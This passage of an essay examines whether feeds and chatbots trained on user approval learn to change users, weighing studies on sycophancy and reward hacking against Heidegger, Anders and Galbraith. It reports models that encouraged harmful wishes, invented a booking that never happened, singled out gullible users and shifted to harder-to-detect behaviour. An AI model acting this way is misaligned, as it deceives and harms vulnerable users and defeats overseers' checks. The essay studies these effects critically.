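Large platforms have enough users to detect small shifts in preference. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² people in each group. A shift of 0.05, less than half the effect on X, would need about 6,400 completed surveys per group. Pinterest's test of return visits had about 12 million users in each group and ran for two months. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix that promoted different categories of programme to eight groups of about a million people each, though it measured what they chose to watch and not what they liked. *RecoMind* describes a test that ran a long-horizon policy alongside a myopic one. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month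 comparison of three social media feeds in which participants answered weekly surveys.

Keeping people in the experiment would be harder. Many would abandon a random feed, as they did in India, and those who stayed might be unusually easy to please, so researchers would have to keep surveying the people who left. The experiment would also miss any effect that works through friends and creators, unless researchers assigned whole communities to a feed, such as the speakers of one language on a platform that was new to them.

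Assigning people to a feed to find out whether it manipulates them also raises an ethical problem. Researchers could reduce it by restricting the experiment to topics such as music and cooking, and by agreeing in advance when to stop. These topics would be enough to test the hypothesis, which concerns any taste that makes a person easier to satisfy. The platform would have to commit beforehand to publishing the result, because outsiders can rearrange a feed in the browser but can't train a long-horizon recommender on the company's data.

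## Language models trained on users' approval

A feed can only choose among items other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will judge it. Companies use those judgements to train the next version of the chatbot.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and its developers then adjust it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its score as the language model's reward. Developers now also rely on written principles and synthetic examples, but human feedback remains central. It comes from paid annotators, or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

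Krueger and colleagues warn about systems that "alter human preferences, making them easier to satisfy". The warning applies directly to language models trained on users' approval, because users have usually read an answer before they grade it, and reading it may have changed them.

In the simulated feeds, users clicked first and changed afterwards, so a myopic system had nothing to gain from changing them. But users rate a language model's reply after it has affected them. If a reply persuades someone that a wrong answer is right, that person will give it a thumbs-up. So even training on single replies can reward changing the user, as long as the change comes before the rating.

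A language model can often get approval without changing the user's preferences. Suppose a user approves of 80% of the replies that agree with them and 60% of those that don't. A model trained on single ratings will learn to agree, even if the user never changes. This is enough to produce sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Now suppose a month of agreement raises the 80% to 90%. The user has become easier to satisfy, but training would credit the early replies for this only if the reward counted the whole month's ratings.

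### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when trained directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users, because using real people would have been costly and ethically difficult. The simulated user rated each reply on a ten-point scale, according to the researchers' online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*.

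The training ran in rounds. In each round the model talked with a large number of simulated users, and the researchers marked especially well-rated conversations as thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs-down. A standard training method then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, and the new model went into the next round. It could discover a better-rated way of behaving only through random variation in its replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

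| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish the user already had | Encourage the wish |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree with even the most extreme opinions |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, although the booking tool failed | Report a booking that didn't exist, or steer the user away from booking |
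| Advice about a risky action | The user's good mood after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |

In the therapy and political settings, the model gets its reward by endorsing preferences that users already have, whether wishes or opinions.

In the advice setting, the model does change users. They start out undecided, and the model's reply affects what they do, which affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. This closely resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's user tampering. But Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that users enjoy themselves after taking the harmful action, and they call this set-up unrealistic. The model also changes what users decide, and they don't necessarily come to like its advice more.

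The booking setting contains a smaller but clearer example. In some replies, the system asked whether the user really wanted to make the trip in such bad weather. A user who no longer wants the flight won't be disappointed when the system fails to book it. Elster's fox came up with its own reason for not wanting the grapes, but here the system that can't book the flight supplies the reason, and it earns a better rating if the user accepts it.

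These rewards covered conversations of only one step in the therapy and political settings and two in the others. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, because training became unstable. We can therefore infer little from this result about what a model would learn with a better long-horizon method.

### Singling out susceptible users

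Many people in a therapy-like conversation would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and gave harmful replies low ratings.

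When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to single them out, encouraging their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everybody would have lowered its score with the other 98%, so it scored best if it could tell the two groups apart. The result also held when the background information no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it. It can learn only what works on annotators in general. A user who describes their problems at length gives the model a lot of information about themselves, especially if it remembers earlier conversations.

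But the 2% in this experiment were ready to reward harmful replies before they had read any, so the model found susceptible people rather than making them so. This is closer to finding a topic someone already liked than to changing their taste.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem because the model behaved normally with nearly everyone. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. Filtering helped more than the safety examples, but neither was reliable, and in some cases the model shifted to behaviour that was harder to detect.

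These results depend on the simulated users. If some people give ratings like these, training on the ratings can produce a model that exploits those people. Williams and colleagues think a small minority of real users plausibly give such ratings, but they had no way to count them.

### Love Reactions

At least one company has trained a chatbot on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose users could leave a "Love Reaction" on a message. Engineers trained two versions to earn more of these reactions, giving them moderate weight in one and heavy weight in the other. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the moderate-weight version earned 9.7% more Love Reactions than the original, and the heavy-weight version earned 28% more.

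The heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a goodbye. This makes sense if the reward is the reaction to a single message, but it would be strange if the system were rewarded for keeping people talking. The engineers found that the training mainly affected the chatbot's personality. A more likeable personality could explain the extra reactions without any change in what users liked.

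### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

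The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up ratings.

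Before the release, OpenAI had given the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to persuade OpenAI to release it.

Everything in OpenAI's account is consistent with the model flattering preferences its users already had. People liked the agreeable answers in the test, and the model was in general use for less than a week. OpenAI does not report whether its users' tastes changed.

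In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible remedy for flattery that people enjoy at first and then tire of, much as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. But it could also reward gradual changes in users that a single thumbs-up would not capture. If someone became happier with the chatbot because they had come to expect constant agreement, a measure of long-term satisfaction would count that as an improvement.

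### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, put users at risk of losing touch with reality or their own values. Most of their data came from Anthropic. They used other language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation potentially *disempowering* if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

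Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. Users who showed signs of acting against their values had typically sent a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it.

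False beliefs usually came from sycophantic agreement with something the user already suspected, and much less often from facts the model had made up. The user asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. In one cluster of conversations, people began with suspicions and ended with elaborate theories of surveillance by colleagues, relatives or government agencies. In a case like this, it is hard to separate flattering the user's beliefs from changing them, since each agreeable reply suits what the user believes at that moment and may also push those beliefs further. We also can't tell from a single transcript what the person would have come to believe without the chatbot.

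Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But users gave clearly below-average ratings when there were signs, often their own statements of regret, that they had acted or judged against their values.

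If a developer used these ratings directly as a reward, training could therefore favour changes that people don't notice and discourage those they regret. Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, would presumably press thumbs-up once he had become a conspiracy theorist. But the ratings don't prove that the false beliefs caused the approval. People who want confirmation may like getting it, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging conversation.

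A preference model may not reproduce every tendency in the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used an ordinary Anthropic preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. This suggests that the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly rewarded nor corrected for disempowering replies on these prompts.

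### What agreement does to the person

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sycophantic answers affect people's judgement. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

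Cheng and colleagues then measured the effects of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model, which the researchers had set up either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People who got endorsement rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought the answers were better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

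A single conversation changed what people thought about a quarrel, and they preferred the model that agreed with them. They may already have had that preference, so the result doesn't show that the conversation made them more receptive to agreement. The study compared the agreeing model with a disapproving one, because people tended to read attempts at neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from being contradicted.

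*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and did include a neutral model. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

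People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to their chatbot instead of to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. This can benefit a chatbot even if the user likes it no more than before, because the alternatives now seem worse.

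One result comes especially close to showing that flattery worked better with repetition. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper than in the neutral group. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so it can't have built up knowledge of them. The change was probably in the participants, though they may just have got better at explaining themselves to a chatbot. No other rating of the conversations rose over time, including helpfulness, and the shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. These results give some evidence that the response to flattery grew, but hardly any evidence of a runaway process.

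In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Because the trial was so short, this choice reflects preferences people already had.

Talking to a chatbot can shift people's choices even when the chatbot isn't especially sycophantic. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

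Many of these people may have learned something rather than changed their tastes. They thought the AI was more supportive than they had expected, much as Russell's Harriet discovers that she likes durian. A 28-day study by Shi and colleagues with OpenAI makes a passing mood a less likely explanation. Among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

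### Rewarding a reply or a relationship

In these experiments, researchers chose how the chatbots behaved, mostly by giving them instructions. None of the chatbots learned to be agreeable by tracking the same participants' approval over time. The experiments can show which changes in people a long-horizon learner might exploit, but not whether a company's training has produced a model that exploits them.

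*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests what such a learner might find. The researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions became 5.83 percentage points more interested in future AI companionship than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers warn that this could create a self-reinforcing cycle of demand.

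A thumbs-up on one reply wouldn't measure that later demand, but a reward based on whether the user returns next month would. The effect was strongest when the model's relationship-seeking behaviour was moderate rather than as intense as possible. A system trained on return visits might therefore settle on a manner that few people would recognise as flattery.

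## Whether Heidegger predicted the technical result

The technical result is the same for feeds and chatbots. If people's responses determine a system's score, some change in people would raise that score by more than is lost in causing the change, and the learning method credits the system with the later gain, then the system will tend to learn to cause the change, given enough data. If one of these conditions fails, training gives the system no incentive to steer anyone, though it may still change people by accident.

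Heidegger wrote nothing of this form, and it would be silly to expect a discount factor in a lecture from 1953. But we can hold him to the standard we would apply to an economist who was supposed to have foreseen a crash. A claim counts as a prediction if it meets four tests:

- It picks out this outcome from others that resemble it.
- It could have turned out to be false.
- It gives a reason why the outcome should happen.
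- It came first.

Heidegger does well on the last test, since he gave his Bremen lectures seventy years before Russell's *Human Compatible*. But he was not the first, because Morgenstern made his argument about forecasts in 1928 and Wiener published his first book on cybernetics in 1948.

The second test is harder, and *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) shows what it requires. The study tests a theory called the prediction imperative, which holds that companies profit more from users whose preferences are hard to change, because those users are more predictable. If the theory is right, Amazon's recommendations should have made it harder over the years for readers to change their preferences. The study uses a large set of Amazon book data to calculate a "Barrier-to-Exit" for users whose preferences did change. The measure is disputable, but a flat or falling barrier would have counted against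 the theory.

### The five propositions and their counterparts

*People count as stock.* This claim fits nearly all the models, but as an assumption, not a finding. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender's only data on a reader are six numbers, which count articles shown and clicked. The definition of user tampering also involves interests that those numbers leave out, so a researcher needs more than the recommender's data to tell whether it has changed the reader.

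Heidegger's claim that the media arrange opinion so that it is on call closely resembles the technical result. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe how their recommender learned a strategy with three phases, in which it profiles readers, polarises them, and then satisfies the preferences it has hardened. By the last phase it can get clicks whenever it shows the right article, which is close to what Heidegger meant by opinion being available on demand. When Kasirzadeh and Evans tried the trained system on four new kinds of reader, including partisans more extreme than any in its training, the strategy still worked and had the same three phases.

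But Heidegger's newspapers produce a set opinion in a whole public, whereas the recommender hardens the views of left-wing and right-wing readers in opposite directions and gains from both. He also never says that the press profits from changing its readers, and without that gain an algorithm would not learn to change them. The evidence from real platforms so far fits his version better than the technical one. X's feed algorithm changed some people's opinions, but nobody has shown that this raised the algorithm's score.

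*Unpredictability counts as a disturbance.* This is the other close match. In the first of Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, the learner can't get better at guessing a random number, but it can stop the number from varying. Heidegger's futurologists treat human freedom in much the same way when they try to eliminate it through planning.

However, the match depends on how the system is scored. A system scored on clicks loses nothing when a user unexpectedly clicks on everything, so Heidegger's phrase suits Krueger and colleagues' news site better than the click maximisers that worried Russell. Heidegger also overlooks that a system can deal with a disturbance by driving away the people who cause it.

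The simulations support Heidegger's claim that nobody directs the process, but only in a weak sense, since nobody asked the learners in the unit tests to sacrifice a good score now for a better one later. Krueger and colleagues argue that a score specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means, so an engineer who changes the training method may change what the system does to people. If engineers can start the process by adding an outer loop, and in simple cases stop it by swapping learners between environments, then people do direct it, even if they do so badly and without noticing. Heidegger's stronger claim, that enframing isn't a human product at all, has no counterpart in the technical papers.

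Heidegger's claim that people take part, and so are never mere stock, has no counterpart in the technical result either. Most of the simulated users take part only because the software needs their clicks. Carroll and colleagues' users choose their own next tastes, but a formula determines the choice. No experiment could bear on Heidegger's claim anyway, because it concerns what people are. In his view, even if a feed completely rewrote someone's tastes, that person would still be someone to whom things appear as stock, rather than a piece of stock.

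Much more of the technical papers' content is missing from Heidegger than Heidegger's is from the papers. Many of their findings concern when a system has an incentive to change people. Steering people doesn't help a system if its planning horizon is too short or its effect on them is too weak. Competition reduces what a firm can gain from steering, and a system that plans as if people's tastes will stay fixed has no incentive to steer them. Heidegger gives no reason to expect any of these conditions to matter.

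### The case for Heidegger

His defenders can still point to the Munich and Athens lectures. Together, these describe a self-regulating process that runs on information, works to remove people's unpredictability through planning, and encloses them in possibilities computed for them, although no person set out to achieve this. That is a good short description of a modern feed, and Heidegger gave it decades before software selected people's news.

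Heidegger also recognised early that controlling information would matter more than extracting energy. Sanguineti calls his view of cybernetics clairvoyant, and thinks everything in the 1965 lecture would keep its meaning and become more topical if we replaced "cybernetics" with "artificial intelligence".

In a 1969 seminar in Le Thor, France, Heidegger came closest to saying why anyone would benefit from changing what people want. In the passages Sanguineti quotes, Heidegger says that consumer goods have replaced objects, and that an imperative of ever-new needs makes each new thing obsolete almost as soon as it appears. An economy that depends on new needs presumably profits when people acquire them. Anders and Galbraith had by then been describing this benefit for over a decade.

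A defender might add that philosophers describe general kinds of process and leave the details to others. If someone says that any institution that judges itself by a count will end up altering what it counts, they have made a prediction, even without naming the institution or the date. On this view, Krueger and colleagues' news site and Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender are instances of what Heidegger described in general.

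### What he forecast and what he didn't

Heidegger did occasionally make forecasts. According to Sanguineti, Heidegger said in a 1964 lecture for UNESCO that it took no prophecy to see that cybernetics would soon determine and guide the other sciences. Taken literally, this was wrong, since cybernetics declined as a separate discipline from the 1970s onwards. The forecast looks much better if "cybernetics" means artificial intelligence, as Sanguineti takes it to, while conceding that the two aren't strictly the same. That may be a fair reading of Heidegger, but it is hard for a forecast to fail if we can decide afterwards what its main term refers to. In any case, this forecast is about the sciences and not about what people want.

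Heidegger mostly describes technology's effect on people as something that has already happened. In the Munich lecture, he says the real threat "has already affected man in his essence". If this had already happened by 1953, nothing YouTube did half a century later can count as his prediction coming true.

Heidegger also begins the lecture by asking his audience to follow the path of the thinking and not to fix on isolated sentences. Finding a prediction about recommender systems in the lecture requires isolating the sentence about newspapers and magazines. He would probably have refused credit for a prediction, since he thought futurologists only extended the present into the future.

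### A claim about all modern technology

Suppose a platform runs two recommenders that are identical except for the discount factor. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-horizon one served users' original tastes much worse. Heidegger's account applies equally to both, because each represents users as a record of past behaviour and is designed to maximise yield. His account therefore gives us no basis for choosing which one to switch off.

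We can also put this in terms of evidence. When we observe something, the odds we give to a claim should change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

Suppose a long-horizon feed begins to show people items they are unlikely to click, and gains more clicks later than it loses at first. If this is eight times as likely when Russell's argument is right as when it is wrong (an invented figure), we should multiply our odds on the argument by eight. But Heidegger's enframing makes the observation neither more nor less likely, because people can count as stock whether or not their tastes have changed. Our odds on Heidegger should therefore stay the same. For the same reason, null results such as Kalra's don't count against him.

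Philosophers of technology have long complained that Heidegger treats all technologies alike. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), Andrew Feenberg objects that Heidegger argues at such a high level of abstraction that he can't tell electricity from atom bombs. Don Ihde, in *Heidegger's Technologies* (2010), describes the resulting analysis as one-size-fits-all. The worst example is Heidegger's own claim, in one of the Bremen lectures, that mechanised agriculture is in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. In the Munich version he kept only the remark about agriculture.

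The Munich lecture contains a possible reply, though Heidegger doesn't make it. A myopic recommender is a little like his windmill, which stores nothing, because it takes users' tastes as they are at each step. A long-horizon recommender may give up clicks now to build up a taste it can draw on later, which looks like storage. So a follower of Heidegger could have used the windmill to distinguish the two systems.

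I find this defence of Heidegger more ingenious than convincing, because both systems store records of their users and the myopic one can also change its users. He would surely have called both modern technology. He also applied the contrast only to things like wind, coal and rivers, never to an audience.

Heidegger anticipated the worry but didn't predict the result. Two of his five propositions describe the behaviour of the simulated systems surprisingly well. But he doesn't explain why changing people would help a system meet its objective, and it is hard to think of any finding that would have shown him wrong.

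### Are penalties only more ordering?

A Heideggerian can turn the criticism round and ask what the engineers' remedies change. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, makes the general argument. Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, takes the example of fairness, which engineers often express as

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G_1, G_2) \le \epsilon.$$

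Here *L* is the model's error, *d* measures the disparity between two groups of people, and ε is the largest disparity the engineers will allow. Justice has become a constraint in an optimisation problem, where it can be traded against accuracy. Shakeri accepts that such methods are valuable, but argues that they improve the calculation and do not address whether calculation is the right way to approach justice.

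Carroll and colleagues' penalty is open to the same objection. An ordinary recommender only forecasts what users will click. The penalised one must also estimate the tastes they arrived with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. To protect people's preferences, the platform has to keep an inventory of them, including some they never had. It then treats one set of changes as safe and judges the rest against them. A Heideggerian could fairly call this a more thorough way of ordering people.

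An engineer can accept that both systems are enframing and still think the difference between them matters. Judged by users' original tastes, the penalised long-horizon system did far better than the ordinary one. People who have to live with one of these feeds have good reason to care which it is. If we only call both systems enframing, we leave out the difference those people would most want to know about.

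The objection also applies less to myopic systems, context swapping and chronological feeds, because they don't require the platform to learn anything more about its users.

Shakeri makes a stronger point in asking when not to optimise. No penalty can settle whether a platform should rank political news by engagement at all. Shakeri notes that some algorithmic justice researchers have turned instead to rights of appeal, fair procedures and involving affected communities in design. Ashton and Franklin's proposal to ask users for consent is similar in spirit.

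Shakeri's own solution is less persuasive. Shakeri would treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, rather than as a developing mind. "Pseudo-problems" such as alignment would then disappear, because engineers would simply calibrate the instrument to serve the person responsible for using it. But a hammer doesn't adjust itself according to its owner's reactions. If engineers calibrate a system by those reactions, it may score better by changing the owner, and it doesn't need a mind to do so. Each learner in Krueger and colleagues' first unit test consisted of just two adjustable numbers, and populations of them still learned to make the world easier to predict.

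Shakeri also wants people to supply the purpose and the machine to supply the calculation. This division of labour is sensible when the purpose is independent of the machine, but it gives people less protection when the machine can influence their purpose.

### Anders, Galbraith and Hayek

Some of Heidegger's contemporaries came closer. His former student Günther Anders published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Humanity*) in 1956. In a long essay on radio and television, Anders argues that mass production needs mass consumers, and that broadcasting produces them in their own homes. Listeners turn themselves into suitable customers, and they pay for the equipment instead of receiving a wage. In Anders's view, every offer works as a command to need what is on offer. One of his examples is Coca-Cola, which he thought quenched thirst but also created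 a thirst for itself, and this demand guaranteed more production.

In Anders's account, unlike in the story of the forester, somebody gains when people change, and the gain feeds back into the process that changed them. Nine years before Heidegger's 1965 lecture on cybernetics, Anders also wrote that people look like defective designs when we judge them by the standards of their machines. He discussed efforts to correct these defects, using the English term "human engineering".

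People told Anders that anyone who disliked the broadcasts could turn the set off. He replied that they would still live among people shaped by it. In Bremen in 1949, Heidegger had made a related remark about radio, describing listeners as pieces of the stock who remain confined to that role even if they feel free to turn the dial. Their point is a problem for experiments that change one person's feed and leave everyone else's unchanged.

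Anders's account doesn't include a system that learns. A broadcaster in 1956 sent everyone the same programme and couldn't find out how it had affected each listener, let alone adjust the next programme in response. Anders also relied on observation and argument, and didn't measure anyone's needs before and after.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar case in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that producers use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants that their goods then satisfy, which he called the *dependence effect*. He rejected the idea that an economy must be doing well if it satisfies more wants. He imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. We would applaud anyone who supplied them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each attempt to satisfy them stirred them up further,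 we would question whether this was a rational way to live.

Galbraith's argument about shirts also applies to videos when a recommender counts engagement from users it has already changed. Of the older arguments, his is the closest to Carroll and colleagues' worry about a system that scores its results by the preferences it has produced.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from those around them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence tastes, but denied that any one of them could determine what people want, since each competes with other producers and with every other influence on a person's life.

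The point about novels is right, and it counts against distrusting a taste merely because a feed introduced it. The point about competition depends more on circumstances. A soap manufacturer in 1961 couldn't decide which of its rivals' advertisements each customer saw, or change its own minute by minute as that customer responded. A large platform has roughly this control over the posts in its feed. In Hardt and colleagues' model of performative power, competition weakens steering but doesn't remove the influence of predictions, which supports Hayek only in part.

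Hayek's argument also doesn't change the technical result. A learner rewarded for later clicks will favour whichever taste produces the most clicks, whether for great novels or for conspiracy theories.

| | What changes in people | Who or what gains | How the change happens | When it wouldn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidegger | Opinions | Not stated | People swallow what the press prints | Not stated |
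| Anders | Needs | Makers of goods and programmes | People consume the product | Not stated |
| Galbraith | Wants | Producers | People plan advertising and sales | When wants originate with the person |
| Russell | Preferences, especially political ones | A system scored on clicks | An algorithm learns what raises its reward | Possibly under simple supervised learning |
| Krueger and colleagues | Interests, and who uses the service | A system scored on accuracy | An outer process copies successful learners | When nothing reveals the incentive to the learner |

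Neither Anders nor Galbraith describes a process that learns from its results, although one was already in use. For decades, mail-order advertisers had printed two versions of an advertisement and kept the one that brought back more coupons. Wiener did think about machines that learn, and Sanguineti highlights his worry that they would act too fast for people to notice the bad effects on a society in time to correct them. Heidegger took over Wiener's account of information and control, but Sanguineti finds no mention in him of Wiener's fears about how people might abuse the power it gave them.

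### Influence or independent arrival

The technical papers show no debt to Heidegger. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace their concern to Russell's book and a talk he gave the same year, and then to Krueger and colleagues. They also cite a review of the ethics of recommender systems that covers threats to personal autonomy and identity, so they weren't ignoring philosophical questions. But none of their 38 references is to Heidegger, Anders, Galbraith or Hayek. Krueger and colleagues don't cite these four either. Their sources include statistical work on shifting data, studies of filter bubbles, and warnings about advanced AI from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

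People can absorb an idea without citing it, so this doesn't rule out indirect influence, but researchers could have reached the result without it. Once they have defined a reward that depends on users' responses, they only have to ask what would increase it to see that changing the users is one way.

The two traditions share a source in Wiener, so we can't treat Heidegger's and Russell's accounts of the same danger as wholly independent. Heidegger quoted Wiener on feedback and learning, and Russell quotes his warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

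Heidegger did influence AI research on another question. As Shakeri recounts, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on this tradition to argue that human understanding depends on a background of embodied common sense that programmers can't write down as rules. His argument was about what machines could understand, not how they might change what people want. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores came closer to that second topic in 1986, when they wrote that people who design tools are also designing ways of being. But this is again a claim about tools in general, and it doesn't involve a machine that optimises a score.

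### Heidegger's readers on AI

Recent work on Heidegger and AI has mostly developed separately from the technical research. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, turns to the later Heidegger to explain how technology is transforming us. Thomson considers technologies including nuclear weapons, gene editing, self-driving cars and ChatGPT, and thinks that technology transforms humanity in ways people seem largely unable to comprehend. That may be true of how the world as a whole shows up for us, but researchers can use a survey and a comparison group to find out whether a feed has changed people's opinions of a foreign president.

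Shakeri engages much more closely with how the software works, and says outright that recommender systems shape behaviour as well as predicting it, citing a book about financial models. Shakeri doesn't cite Russell, Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, or Carroll and colleagues. One of Shakeri's examples is a system that maximises engagement and learns that divisive content gets clicks, but a myopic system can learn that too without changing any reader's preferences.

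Language models trained on human feedback learn from the combined preferences of anonymous raters, so Shakeri thinks they speak with the voice of what Heidegger called *das Man*, the anonymous "they" whose average opinions people adopt without making them their own. Shakeri describes the model adapting to the public but doesn't consider whether the public might also adapt to the model, which the experiments on sycophantic chatbots were designed to measure.

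The discount factor γ also appears in an argument that machines have no stake in what they do because they don't face death. Shakeri writes that engineers set γ below 1 to make an infinite sum of rewards converge, not to represent mortality. But discounting by γ is mathematically equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends after each step. A system with γ = 0.9 therefore plans as if it had ten steps on average, counting the present one. In the earlier example of the user with two topics, changing the user starts to yield more reward than leaving them alone at almost exactly this point.
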